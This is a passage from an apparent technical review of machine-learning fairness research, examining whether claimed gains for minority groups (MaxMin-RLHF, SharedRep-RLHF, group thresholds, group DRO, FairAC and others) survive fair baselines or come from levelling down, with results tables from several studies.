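The shortfall also limits how much the majority can have lost against the 1:1 baseline, since that baseline cannot have done better than the best one. In P1, the minority gained 8.03 points over the 1:1 model, and the majority lost at most 1.05 points. "Without compromising" the majority reasonably describes this result if a loss of about one point is acceptable, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not set an acceptable margin of loss. The evidence supports a moderate gain for this minority with little or no loss for the majority, which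 is a good result but a less striking one than the abstract suggests.

### When the minority supplies little data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with different minority shares. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority less and less well as the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, and the two groups reached rough parity only when that share was about 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues had used exactly 20%, so their small experiment tested the method near the share at which it starts to work well.

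The likely cause is that each reward model is trained only on its own group's data. The theoretical upper limit on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so the limit for a group with 1% of the data is ten times the limit for the whole dataset. Maximin training then optimizes a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that groups share part of the reward model. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, writes the reward for group $u$ as

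$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B w_u \rangle.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, and the matrix $B$ turns it into scores on a few shared traits. Everyone's data helps fit $B$, and only the short list of weights, $w_u$, is specific to each group. If both groups like brief answers, the majority's choices help the reward model score brevity for the minority too. The language model then goes through the same maximin training as before.

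The theory behind the extension is weaker than it looks, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. One lemma gives every group an error limit that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of how much data the group supplied. This cannot hold in general, because if a group supplied no data, the dataset would contain no information about its weights. The proof that sharing beats separate models assumes that every permitted reward model separates the scores of different answers by some minimum margin, but the permitted models include one that scores every answer zero.

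Mukherjee and colleagues changed the groups for their main comparison. In the original GPT-2 test, the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. In the new version, the majority likes short reviews, and the minority's score is 70% positivity and 30% brevity. Both groups now care about brevity, which SharedRep-RLHF can exploit. This is a fair test of whether the method works when groups' preferences overlap, but it gives little evidence about groups as opposed as those in P1.

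### Two measures that disagree

In these experiments, software rather than an LLM judge scores each answer for each group, using its length and, for film reviews, a sentiment classifier. The researchers report each group's mean score and a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer outscores that of a "gold" model. The gold model was trained with maximin on the true scores, so it represents roughly what the method could achieve with perfect reward models. A win rate of 25% can therefore be a respectable result, and it is not comparable with the win rates against Tulu2-7B.

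The table shows the film review results. Each cell gives the figure for MaxMin-RLHF first and SharedRep-RLHF second.

| Minority share | Minority mean score | Majority mean score | Minority win rate (%) | Majority win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.445 → 0.693 | 21.38 → 25.26 | 26.67 → 21.31 |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.670 | 25.21 → 26.01 | 34.25 → 15.37 |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.592 → 0.767 | 28.31 → 31.80 | 40.14 → 31.95 |
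| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.523 → 0.750 | 23.97 → 31.49 | 16.52 → 26.04 |

SharedRep-RLHF is a Pareto improvement over MaxMin-RLHF at all four minority shares when judged by mean score, but only at the 20% share when judged by win rate. At the other three shares, the majority's win rate falls, by almost 19 points in the worst case.

The two measures can disagree because a mean score depends on how good or bad each answer is, while a win rate counts only how often an answer beats the gold model's. Suppose the gold model scores 0.8 on each of three prompts. A model that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 wins one comparison and has a mean of 0.43, while a model that scores 0.7 every time has a higher mean but wins none. MaxMin-RLHF may likewise have given the majority some excellent answers and many poor ones. Most users would probably prefer the steadier model, though someone who can generate several answers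 and keep the best might not.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher win rates for the majority may reflect a bias towards the majority at the minority's expense. Such a bias might justify accepting the majority's loss, but the loss still counts against a claim of Pareto improvement. Readers of the conference paper (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) would not see this loss, because its results table covers only the minority. The majority's figures are in the appendix of the extended version.

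The same appendix complicates the explanation based on scarce data. The gold model's mean score was 0.848 for the majority and 0.808 for the minority. With a minority share of 1%, MaxMin-RLHF fell short of those scores by 0.403 for the majority and 0.218 for the minority, so the group that supplied 99% of the data had the larger shortfall. One possible explanation is that a bad reward model for the minority worsens training for both groups, because many of the language model's updates optimize for that reward model.

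### Where the extension loses

The second task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both groups weighted correctness at 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style that uses guiding questions. The figures again show the change from MaxMin-RLHF to SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority share | Minority mean score | Minority win rate (%) | Majority win rate (%) |
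|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 → 0.310 | 19.92 → 29.72 | 1.91 → 7.25 |
| 5% | 0.137 → 0.288 | 4.93 → 25.32 | 30.42 → 9.50 |
| 10% | 0.194 → 0.293 | 11.43 → 28.90 | 4.69 → 8.15 |
| 15% | 0.317 → 0.277 | 30.52 → 24.92 | 10.42 → 7.86 |
| 20% | 0.296 → 0.270 | 31.65 → 22.76 | 3.18 → 8.20 |

The majority's mean score also rose from 0.405 to 0.598 at a minority share of 1%, and from 0.574 to 0.587 at 10%, so both groups gained on both measures at these shares. These are the study's best candidates for real Pareto improvements. At 5%, the minority's win rate rose fivefold while the majority's fell by more than two thirds.

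At 15% and 20%, SharedRep-RLHF did worse for the minority than MaxMin-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this but say that MaxMin-RLHF's advantage came at the majority's expense. That is true at 20%, but at 15% the majority also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF, with a mean score of 0.538 against 0.530, so the older method was better there for both groups on both measures. This pattern makes sense if sharing helps mainly when a group has too little data to learn from alone. Once the minority has enough data, its own reward model may capture its preferences better than a mixture of shared traits.

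In the third task, a small chatbot answered everyday requests. The majority wanted answers that were mostly harmless and partly helpful, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's mean score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. But the majority's win rate rose from 41% to 43%, the reverse of what happened in most of the film review results. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the win rate and conclude that the minority can gain without compromising the majority. By mean score, however, the majority was already the worse-off group, and the new method made it considerably worse off, which maximin training is supposed to prevent.

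All these comparisons use MaxMin-RLHF as the baseline. None of the tables includes an ordinary single-reward model, so even where SharedRep-RLHF helped both groups, the majority might have done even better under standard RLHF.

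## How weak baselines create apparent gains

The 33% gain in the MaxMin-RLHF abstract depended on a baseline trained on unbalanced data. A baseline can also be weak because it uses a worse type of model, received less tuning, or had less computing power. A new method may then beat it for every group, even if the part meant to make the method fairer has no effect.

Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a loan, and researchers propose a method that combines a newer type of model with a penalty for unequal errors. The accuracies below are invented.

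| Model | Group A accuracy | Group B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| Newer model with the penalty | 84 | 77 |
| Newer model without the penalty | 86 | 76 |

Both groups of the bank's customers do better under the new method than under the old model, so a claim of Pareto improvement would be true. But all of group A's gain and six of group B's seven points come from the newer type of model. The penalty raised group B's result by one point and lowered group A's by two, so it would be a mistake to expect that adding it to another strong model won't make either group worse off.

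Differences between model types can easily be large enough to create an apparent gain. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more than twenty fairness techniques on ten datasets, using both neural networks and XGBoost, a program that builds predictions from many small decision trees. They measured fairness by calibration error, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, in the worst-served group. Plain XGBoost was often better than neural networks with fairness techniques added. On average across six census datasets, even the least accurate version of XGBoost was more accurate than the best neural network. A researcher who added a useless fairness technique to XGBoost and compared the result with a neural network would probably have found an improvement.

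### Two errors in comparisons with group thresholds

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed postprocessing, a simple way to equalise error rates between groups. It leaves a trained model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two errors distorted these comparisons. Researchers compared methods that used different underlying models, and they held postprocessing to a stricter standard of equality than other methods.

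The standard in question is equalised odds. It requires groups to have the same true-positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the same false-positive rate. Few methods achieve exact equality, so Cruz and Hardt allow some slack, $r$:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left( P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a, Y=y] - P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b, Y=y] \right) \le r \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

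Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision, $Y$ is the true outcome and $S$ is the person's group. Suppose two groups have true-positive rates of 80% and 72%, and false-positive rates of 15% and 12%. The larger difference is the 8 percentage points between the true-positive rates, so the model passes when $r = 0.10$ and fails when $r = 0.05$.

Requiring exactly equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups can reduce accuracy. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and a developer can reach the pairs in between by choosing at random between thresholds. The shared pair must be one that every group can reach. This can leave every group but one below its best accuracy, and the developer may have to make some decisions at random. Allowing small differences in these rates lets each group stay closer to its own best pair.

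Popular software made exact equality easy to impose but did not offer postprocessing with slack. Researchers therefore tended to compare a baseline held to exact equality with a new method held only to rough equality. Cruz and Hardt solved postprocessing with slack as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle quickly, and released the code.

### Unprocessing step by step

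To deal with differences between underlying models, Cruz and Hardt invented a procedure they call unprocessing. Suppose a new fairness method has an accuracy of 79% with a violation of 0.05, meaning that it just passes at $r = 0.05$. A postprocessed baseline has an accuracy of 75% with no violation. If the baseline is allowed the same slack of 0.05, its accuracy rises to 77%, which removes half of the new method's lead. Unprocessing can show where the other two points come from. (All these figures are invented.)

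1. Take the risk scores that the new method gives people before it makes any yes-or-no decisions.
2. For each group, find the threshold that makes the decisions most accurate, and ignore fairness. The new method's accuracy rises from 79% to 82%.
3. Compare this with the baseline's accuracy without any fairness constraint, which is 80%. The new method has the better scores, by two points.
4. Postprocess the new method's scores to a violation of 0.05. If the accuracy is again 79%, separate thresholds achieve everything that the method's own fairness training did.

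In this example, the new method's remaining lead comes from better scores. That is useful, but a developer could have gotten the same result by finding a more accurate model and setting thresholds for each group.

Unprocessing hardly changes models that developers trained without a fairness constraint. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% have the outcome. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative costs $c_{FN}$, flagging a person with score $s$ has an expected cost of $(1-s)c_{FP}$, and not flagging them has an expected cost of $s\,c_{FN}$. The best threshold is where the two are equal:

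$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

This threshold is the same for every group, and it is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same.

Postprocessing a calibrated model cannot make it more accurate for any group. Each group already has its most accurate threshold, so moving it can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Postprocessing may still be worthwhile, because a group might care more about its false-positive rate than its accuracy. But if a paper reports that accuracy rose for every group relative to a calibrated model, the gain must have come from better scores.

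### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 algorithms. Four were standard types of model: gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with five fairness methods, which changed either the training data or the training itself. They trained 50 versions of each algorithm with different settings, or 1,000 models per dataset.

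Five of the prediction tasks came from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. These datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. Cruz and Hardt ran each task once with four racial groups and once with two. They also used a smaller survey of medical care, with about 49,000 records, for a total of 11,000 models on six datasets.

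"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" unprocessed all the models for each dataset, resetting their thresholds to maximize accuracy without regard to fairness, and picked the most accurate one. It then postprocessed that single model to allow different levels of fairness violation and compared it with all the others on new data. The postprocessed model was at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. On these datasets, none of the more complicated methods tested, which researchers had developed over seven years, was clearly better than setting thresholds on a good model.

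Theory partly predicts this result. Hardt, Price and Srebro had already proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, postprocessing them is close to the best way of equalising error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of survey data. The medical survey is weaker evidence because its confidence intervals were wide.

In 2017, Blake Woodworth and colleagues showed that postprocessing is not always best by constructing counterexamples for particular loss functions and predictors. A model can be accurate overall and still leave out information that a model with equal error rates would need, and no choice of thresholds can restore it. Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models, but they did not test images or raw text, so the result may not apply to language models. They also measured only overall accuracy and the gap between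 groups, so their study does not show whether any group ended up worse off.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), another benchmark, found that postprocessing does well only when the desired output is a decision. It compared ten fairness methods, including Cruz and Hardt's software, on six datasets. On a task about public health insurance, a model with no fairness method was 78.8% accurate. The strictest test that considered several attributes side by side, such as sex, age and race, required every group's rate of positive decisions to be within 10% of the average. Only two methods passed. Postprocessing was still 77.5% accurate, while the other method's accuracy fell to 49.6%.

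When Defrance and colleagues judged the methods on risk scores, the order changed. They used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Postprocessing lowered AUC from 81.2% to about 69%, because thresholds turn scores into yes-or-no decisions and discard the ranking within each answer. A method designed for scores kept AUC at 81.2%. Postprocessing would therefore be the weak baseline if a doctor or a judge will see the score and make the decision.

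The ranking of methods can also depend on which labels are used to test them. One of the ABCFair datasets covers 856 school students and has two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do, and the actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested against the guesses did worse when tested against the actual results. The dataset is small, but this suggests that a baseline can look strong because the test labels repeat the biases in its training labels.

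### When fairness training makes a model more accurate

Some of Cruz and Hardt's fairness methods were more accurate on new data than gradient boosting alone. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from combining gradient boosting with a fairness method. This seems odd, because a constraint should not make an accurate model easier to find.

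A fairness method may appear to improve on a baseline because it used more computing time. Cruz and Hardt point out that some fairness methods take much longer to train. One of them, exponentiated gradient, trains a series of models on reweighted data and took about ten times as long as plain gradient boosting. Plain gradient boosting might also have improved with that much more computing time.

They also cite two rival explanations. In 2023, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues found that fairness constraints can improve overall performance when some labels are wrong, because the model learns more about rare kinds of people. In 2021, Elliot Creager and colleagues connected fairness constraints with methods for making models robust, which suggests that the constraints could help when new data differ from the training data. If either explanation is right, the fairness component deserves credit for the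 gain.

Computing power cannot easily explain all three cases. In the commuting task, the winning method first removed correlations between race and the other columns of data, a step that adds only a little to training time. Luck in the choice of settings may have contributed. Of the 300 gradient boosting models for each task, 250 used a fairness method, so the best model would usually be one of those 250 even if fairness methods had no effect on the scores. A fair test would give plain gradient boosting as many attempts, and as much computing time, as all the fairness methods together.

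### Random overwriting as a minimum standard

A separate threshold for each group is a hard baseline to beat. In 2021, Max Hort and colleagues introduced a much easier one with Fairea, a tool that tests whether a fairness method does better than deliberately corrupting some of the model's predictions. *ABCFair* describes it as a baseline for the worst possible trade-off.

Fairea takes the original model's predictions and replaces a random 10% of them with a single fixed answer, such as "no". It repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. At 100%, everybody gets the same answer, so the groups' rates of favourable decisions are equal but the model is useless. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes how Fairea plots the accuracy and unfairness of these altered models and joins the points into a line. Because the replacement is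 random, researchers average over many runs. *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023) trained each original model 50 times and repeated the replacement 50 times for each.

Suppose a model is 85% accurate and approves 30% of one group and 20% of another. Answering "no" to everyone would be 75% accurate. If Fairea overwrites half the predictions at random with "no", the approval rates fall to 15% and 10%. This halves the gap from ten points to five and lowers accuracy to about 80%. A fairness method that also cuts the gap to five points beats random overwriting only if it is more than 80% accurate.

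Fairea sorts results into five regions, which *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) also uses:

- **win-win**: accuracy and fairness both improve on the original model
- **good**: fairness improves and accuracy falls, but by less than under random overwriting
- **bad**: fairness improves, but accuracy falls by more than under random overwriting
- **inverted**: accuracy improves and fairness gets worse
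- **lose-lose**: both get worse

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that existing fairness methods made both fairness and performance worse than in the original model (the "lose-lose" region) in 6.4% to 29.2% of cases, depending on the method. The paper's own method did so in 3.8% of cases.

A method can beat the baseline and still reduce accuracy. In *FITNESS* (2023), the new method beat the Fairea baseline in 96.72% of cases, but only 34.90% were win-wins, in which both fairness and accuracy improved. The other 61.82% were good trade-offs, in which the model became fairer but less accurate.

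A win-win need not be a Pareto improvement for the groups. Model Q in the earlier table, for example, would count as a win-win. Fairea also takes the original model as given. If researchers tuned that model badly, a fairness method could reach the win-win region just by being better tuned.

### Standard training with proper tuning

Standard training minimises the average error over all the training data, without regard to groups. Several research teams have tested how much of the apparent progress remains when they implement standard training as carefully as the methods compared with it.

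*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied methods for classifying images from a new source, such as sketches when the training images were photographs and paintings. The groups here are sources of images, called domains, rather than groups of people, but the comparison raises the same problem. The table shows accuracy on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Each figure is for a domain that the model had not seen in training.

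| Domain | Best published method | Tuned standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| Clip art | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Product pictures | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| Photographs | 76.0 | 77.3 |

Standard training, which gives domains no special treatment, beat the specialised method on all four domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, more varied copies of the training images, and careful tuning. If a new method had beaten standard training on every domain, many readers would have credited the method's special treatment of domains.

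They then compared nine algorithms, including standard training, on seven datasets, using the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts for each algorithm. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, standard training averaged 67.0% and the best method 67.2%. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever domain has the largest error and so resembles maximin training, averaged 65.5%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported 63.3% for standard training and 60.9% for group DRO on five of these datasets.

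Averages can hide a real advantage on one kind of problem. One of the seven datasets contains handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. When researchers chose settings using images from the test domain, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% on these digits, against 58.5% for standard training. Developers normally lack such images, so this result shows what the method could do with ideal tuning rather than what they should expect.

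In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for classifiers that have to work for every known group. Their simplest alternative was to throw away data until all groups were the same size. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and ran each five times. The table gives accuracy in the worst-served group.

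| Method | CelebA (faces) | Waterbirds (birds) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | CivilComments (online comments) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Equal-sized groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. With careful tuning, it was barely better on average than standard training. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size did surprisingly well. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, yet the model trained on them did better on its worst group than any other model in the table.

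Group DRO has the best average because of MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by at least 8.4 points. Over the other three datasets, training on equal-sized groups did slightly better, averaging 82.2% against group DRO's 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues think the misleading clue in MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never", affects too few examples to justify discarding so much data. Because the alternatives were well tuned, the large gain on MultiNLI is good evidence that group DRO sometimes helps the worst group. The table does not include results for the other groups.

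Group labels mattered most when choosing among trained models. The table reports results for the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data, and finding those settings requires group labels for that data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group average for standard training fell by 15.6 points, to 57.9%. Comparing that figure with group DRO's 80.5% would suggest a gain of 22.6 points, but the gain is only 7 points when the settings for both methods are chosen by worst-group accuracy.

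*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* raised accuracy in the worst-served Waterbirds group from 57.3% to 80.8%, but standard training reached 85.5% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose their settings and tried many combinations. Still, a developer who has such labels could probably get most or all of that gain without a new method.

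### Medical images

Pareto improvements would be especially valuable in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can harm patients in any group. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They compared standard training with ten other algorithms, some designed for fairness and others for general robustness. None was significantly better than standard training at raising AUC in the worst-served group, narrowing the gap between groups or raising overall AUC. The same was true when they tested models on images from a different hospital or scanner.

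Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues instead discarded every version that another version dominated, then kept the remaining version with the highest AUC for its worst-served group. This rule did significantly better for the worst-served group than the usual one, with no significant loss in overall AUC. A paper that uses this rule for a new method but not for the baseline would therefore credit the method with a gain that came from choosing models differently.

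The other algorithms may still help, despite the lack of a significant difference. The test compared the average ranks of eleven algorithms over a limited number of datasets, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps, ranked highest for both worst-group and overall AUC. Zong and colleagues say that methods like SWAD consistently improved performance for all groups, though sometimes by more for the groups that were already ahead. If larger studies confirm this, SWAD would be a real Pareto improvement. SWAD does not use group membership, so the improvement would come from better training in general.

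### A result that held up

Some claims hold up when researchers repeat the experiments. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (De Jong, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) repeated experiments on a method for making predictions about people in a network when some people's details are missing. FairAC fills in the missing details from each person's connections. It also trains a second model to guess a sensitive attribute, such as nationality, from the result, and adjusts the filled-in details until the guesses fail.

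Dongliang Guo, Zhixuan Chu and Sheng Li claimed in the original paper that FairAC reduces unfairness while keeping accuracy comparable to that of other methods. De Jong and colleagues found the same on all three original datasets. They measured unfairness as the sum of the gaps between groups in the rate of positive predictions and in the true-positive rate. On a Slovak social network, this sum fell from 9.15 percentage points with an ordinary network model to 0.58 with FairAC, while accuracy went from 67.9% to 67.0%. De Jong and colleagues needed the original code to do this because the paper left out important training details, and they had to ask Guo and colleagues for the random seeds.

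The paper also tests a version that fills in missing details but has no fairness training. Comparing the full method with this version can show which part produces the improvement. The table gives the total gap on another part of the same social network.

| Share of people with missing details | Ordinary model | Filling in only | FairAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.26 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 3.08 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
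| 50% | 6.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 10.64 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Filling in the missing details accounts for at least four fifths of the reduction in every row. Fairness training seems to help when many details are missing, but each figure averages only three runs, and the differences between the last two columns are small. The reported improvement over the ordinary model was real, but most of it did not come from FairAC's fairness training.

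FairAC also has limits that the original experiments did not reveal. When de Jong and colleagues used age as the sensitive attribute, the total gap was 47.4 points with FairAC, larger than the 45.3 with the ordinary model. Age was important for predicting the target, so FairAC could not hide it and still meet the minimum accuracy the experimenters had set.

### What a fair baseline needs

The most informative baseline for a fairness method is usually the same system with the fairness component switched off. Both versions should use the same type and size of model, the same training data and the same additional steps, such as filling in missing details. The comparison between PAFO and P-RLHF, the method PAFO extends, is of this kind. If a method changes too much of the system for its fairness component to be switched off, unprocessing can at least show whether its underlying scores are better.

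Researchers should also try as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, and choose among them by the same rule. If the new method takes ten times as long to train, trying the same number of settings is not enough, because a developer could spend the extra time on a larger standard model or a wider search. Papers should therefore report total computing time as well as the number of settings tried.

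Both methods in a comparison should have access to the same group data. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between methods that need no group data, those that need it only for choosing settings, those that also need it for training, and those that need it for every prediction. Group thresholds need it for every prediction, which may be illegal or impractical, so a method that doesn't can be valuable even if it does slightly worse. The natural baseline for such a method is standard training with group labels available for training and for choosing settings. When Hsu and colleagues tested ten methods for XGBoost with no group data, tuning for accuracy came first most often, although it won on only three of the ten datasets.

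Finally, the methods should satisfy the same fairness constraint to the same degree. If one method leaves a five-point gap between groups, the baseline should be allowed the same gap. It is best to report results at several limits on the gap, since one method may be better when the limit is strict and another when it is loose. Researchers should also judge both methods on the output that people will use, whether that is a score or a decision.

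A baseline that meets these conditions shows what the fairness component adds. With one, the bank in the first example would see that it has to decide whether a one-point gain for group B is worth a two-point loss for group A.

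## Fairness gaps that close because groups do worse

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% accurate for group B. A developer retrains it to be fairer, and both accuracies become 79%. The fairness gap has fallen from ten points to zero, but accuracy has dropped 11 points for A and one point for B. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the model is also less accurate for B, the group the developer wanted to help.

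### Why a gap penalty allows it

Many fairness methods add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times |\text{error}_A - \text{error}_B|.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the gap. If the groups are equally large, the original model scores $15 + 10\lambda$ and the retrained one scores 21, so training selects the retrained model whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.6. The penalty falls by the same amount whether B improves by a point or A gets worse by a point. Making a model worse is easy, and a model that guesses at random has no gap.

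The penalty alone does not explain why B loses. A developer who knew everyone's group could spoil some of A's predictions and reach 80 and 80, which is better for both groups than 79 and 79. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation for image classifiers. They split the expected error of group $g$ into three parts, $N_g + B_g + V_g$. The first is noise in the labels, the second is systematic failure to fit the data, and the third is error that depends on which training examples the model happened to see. A large neural network can classify almost all its training images correctly, so the first two parts nearly vanish and the gap between groups 1 and 2 is roughly

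$$|V_1 - V_2|.$$

These remaining errors appear only on new images. On the training images, there is almost no gap for a penalty to reduce, so the penalty cannot shift errors from one group to the other. It can still disturb training and make the network less accurate overall, which moves both groups' accuracy closer to chance and narrows the gap between them.

Standard reports make this hard to notice. With two groups of known size, a reader can work out each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy and the accuracy gap. But papers often report the gap in a different rate, such as the true-positive rate, and then the reader can't work out how either group did from those two numbers.

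### Seven methods tested on faces

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, training networks to recognise 13 attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile. The groups were people the dataset labels male and everyone else. The table shows how results with each method differed from those of the same kind of network without it, averaged over the attributes. "Higher" and "lower" mean the group with the higher or lower figure for each attribute. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

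| Method | Accuracy, higher group | Accuracy, lower group | True-positive rate, higher group | True-positive rate, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 | 72.29 → 67.41 | 57.09 → 59.74 |
| Domain-independent | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 | 72.29 → 75.61 | 57.09 → 66.05 |
| Gap penalty | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 | 73.88 → 56.11 | 61.34 → 52.34 |
| FairMixup | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 | 80.89 → 47.85 | 72.92 → 44.27 |
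| g-SMOTE | 94.46 → 94.59 | 90.14 → 90.35 | 73.88 → 73.43 | 61.34 → 58.32 |

The gap penalty cut the gap in true-positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.8, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. But the network missed many more true cases in both groups. Reporting only the gap and overall accuracy would hide this loss. FairMixup more than halved its gap, but the true-positive rates fell by 33 points in one group and 29 in the other.

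The paper's abstract says existing methods degrade performance across all groups, which slightly overstates its results. All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and five lowered the true-positive rate for both groups. Of the other two, weighting raised the lower true-positive rate but reduced the higher one, and the domain-independent method raised both.

g-SMOTE creates extra training faces by blending similar ones with an image generator. It is a small Pareto improvement in accuracy, which fits the theory that networks need to do better on new images. But both true-positive rates fell and the gap between them widened to 15.1 points, so the same change looks like a loss for everyone if missed cases are what matters.

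### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found levelling down in classifiers of medical images. They used 376,206 X-rays from Boston and 222,792 from Stanford, and compared patients by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. For three methods that penalise unequal error rates, they raised the penalty's weight in steps from zero.

A heavy penalty made the ethnic groups' error rates equal, but AUC fell substantially and the predicted probabilities became less reliable. No setting improved overall performance for any group, and whenever a group's recall rose, its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears) fell. Moving a decision threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms but leaves AUC unchanged. The drop in AUC therefore means the models also became worse at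 distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it.

When the researchers chose settings by AUC in the worst-served group, they ended up with weak penalties, and the gaps remained. That rule guards against levelling down but does not equalise error rates.

Some of the gaps may have come from errors in the test labels. The main task was to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had labelled as showing nothing wrong and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group for which the models also seemed to do worst. A penalty that closed this gap might therefore make the model worse for younger patients to match a score that labelling errors had lowered.

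### Newer tests on tables and advertisements

Results differ for tabular data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. They counted how often each method produced a statistically large change in a group's selection rate, the share of its members who get the favourable prediction. Depending on the method, disadvantaged groups had large gains in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and advantaged groups had large losses in 31.3% to 62.5%. True-positive rates followed a similar pattern.

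Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, although their figures do not show that the gains and losses were equal. The contrast with faces fits the theory of Zietlow and colleagues, because models of tabular data usually make many errors on their training data, and a fairness method can redistribute those errors. The choice of outcome may also explain part of the contrast, because a group's selection rate can rise while its predictions become less accurate.

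They then applied the best method only to disadvantaged groups. Those groups kept their gains, advantaged groups lost nothing, and the overall selection rate rose by just 0.01 on average. This would be a Pareto improvement wherever an organisation can approve one more person in every hundred.

If the total number of ads isn't held constant, an ad platform can close a gap in exposure by showing fewer ads. In simulations of ads for important opportunities, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that strong competition from other advertisers could make it optimal for a platform to equalise exposure by showing the ads less to the better-served group. When the platform also had to show as many of these ads as before, at least one group always benefited. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined real ads under a system that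 Meta adopted as part of a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. This drop in total exposure doesn't prove that every group saw fewer ads, but the settlement's measures wouldn't show it if every group had.

### Raising one group without lowering the other

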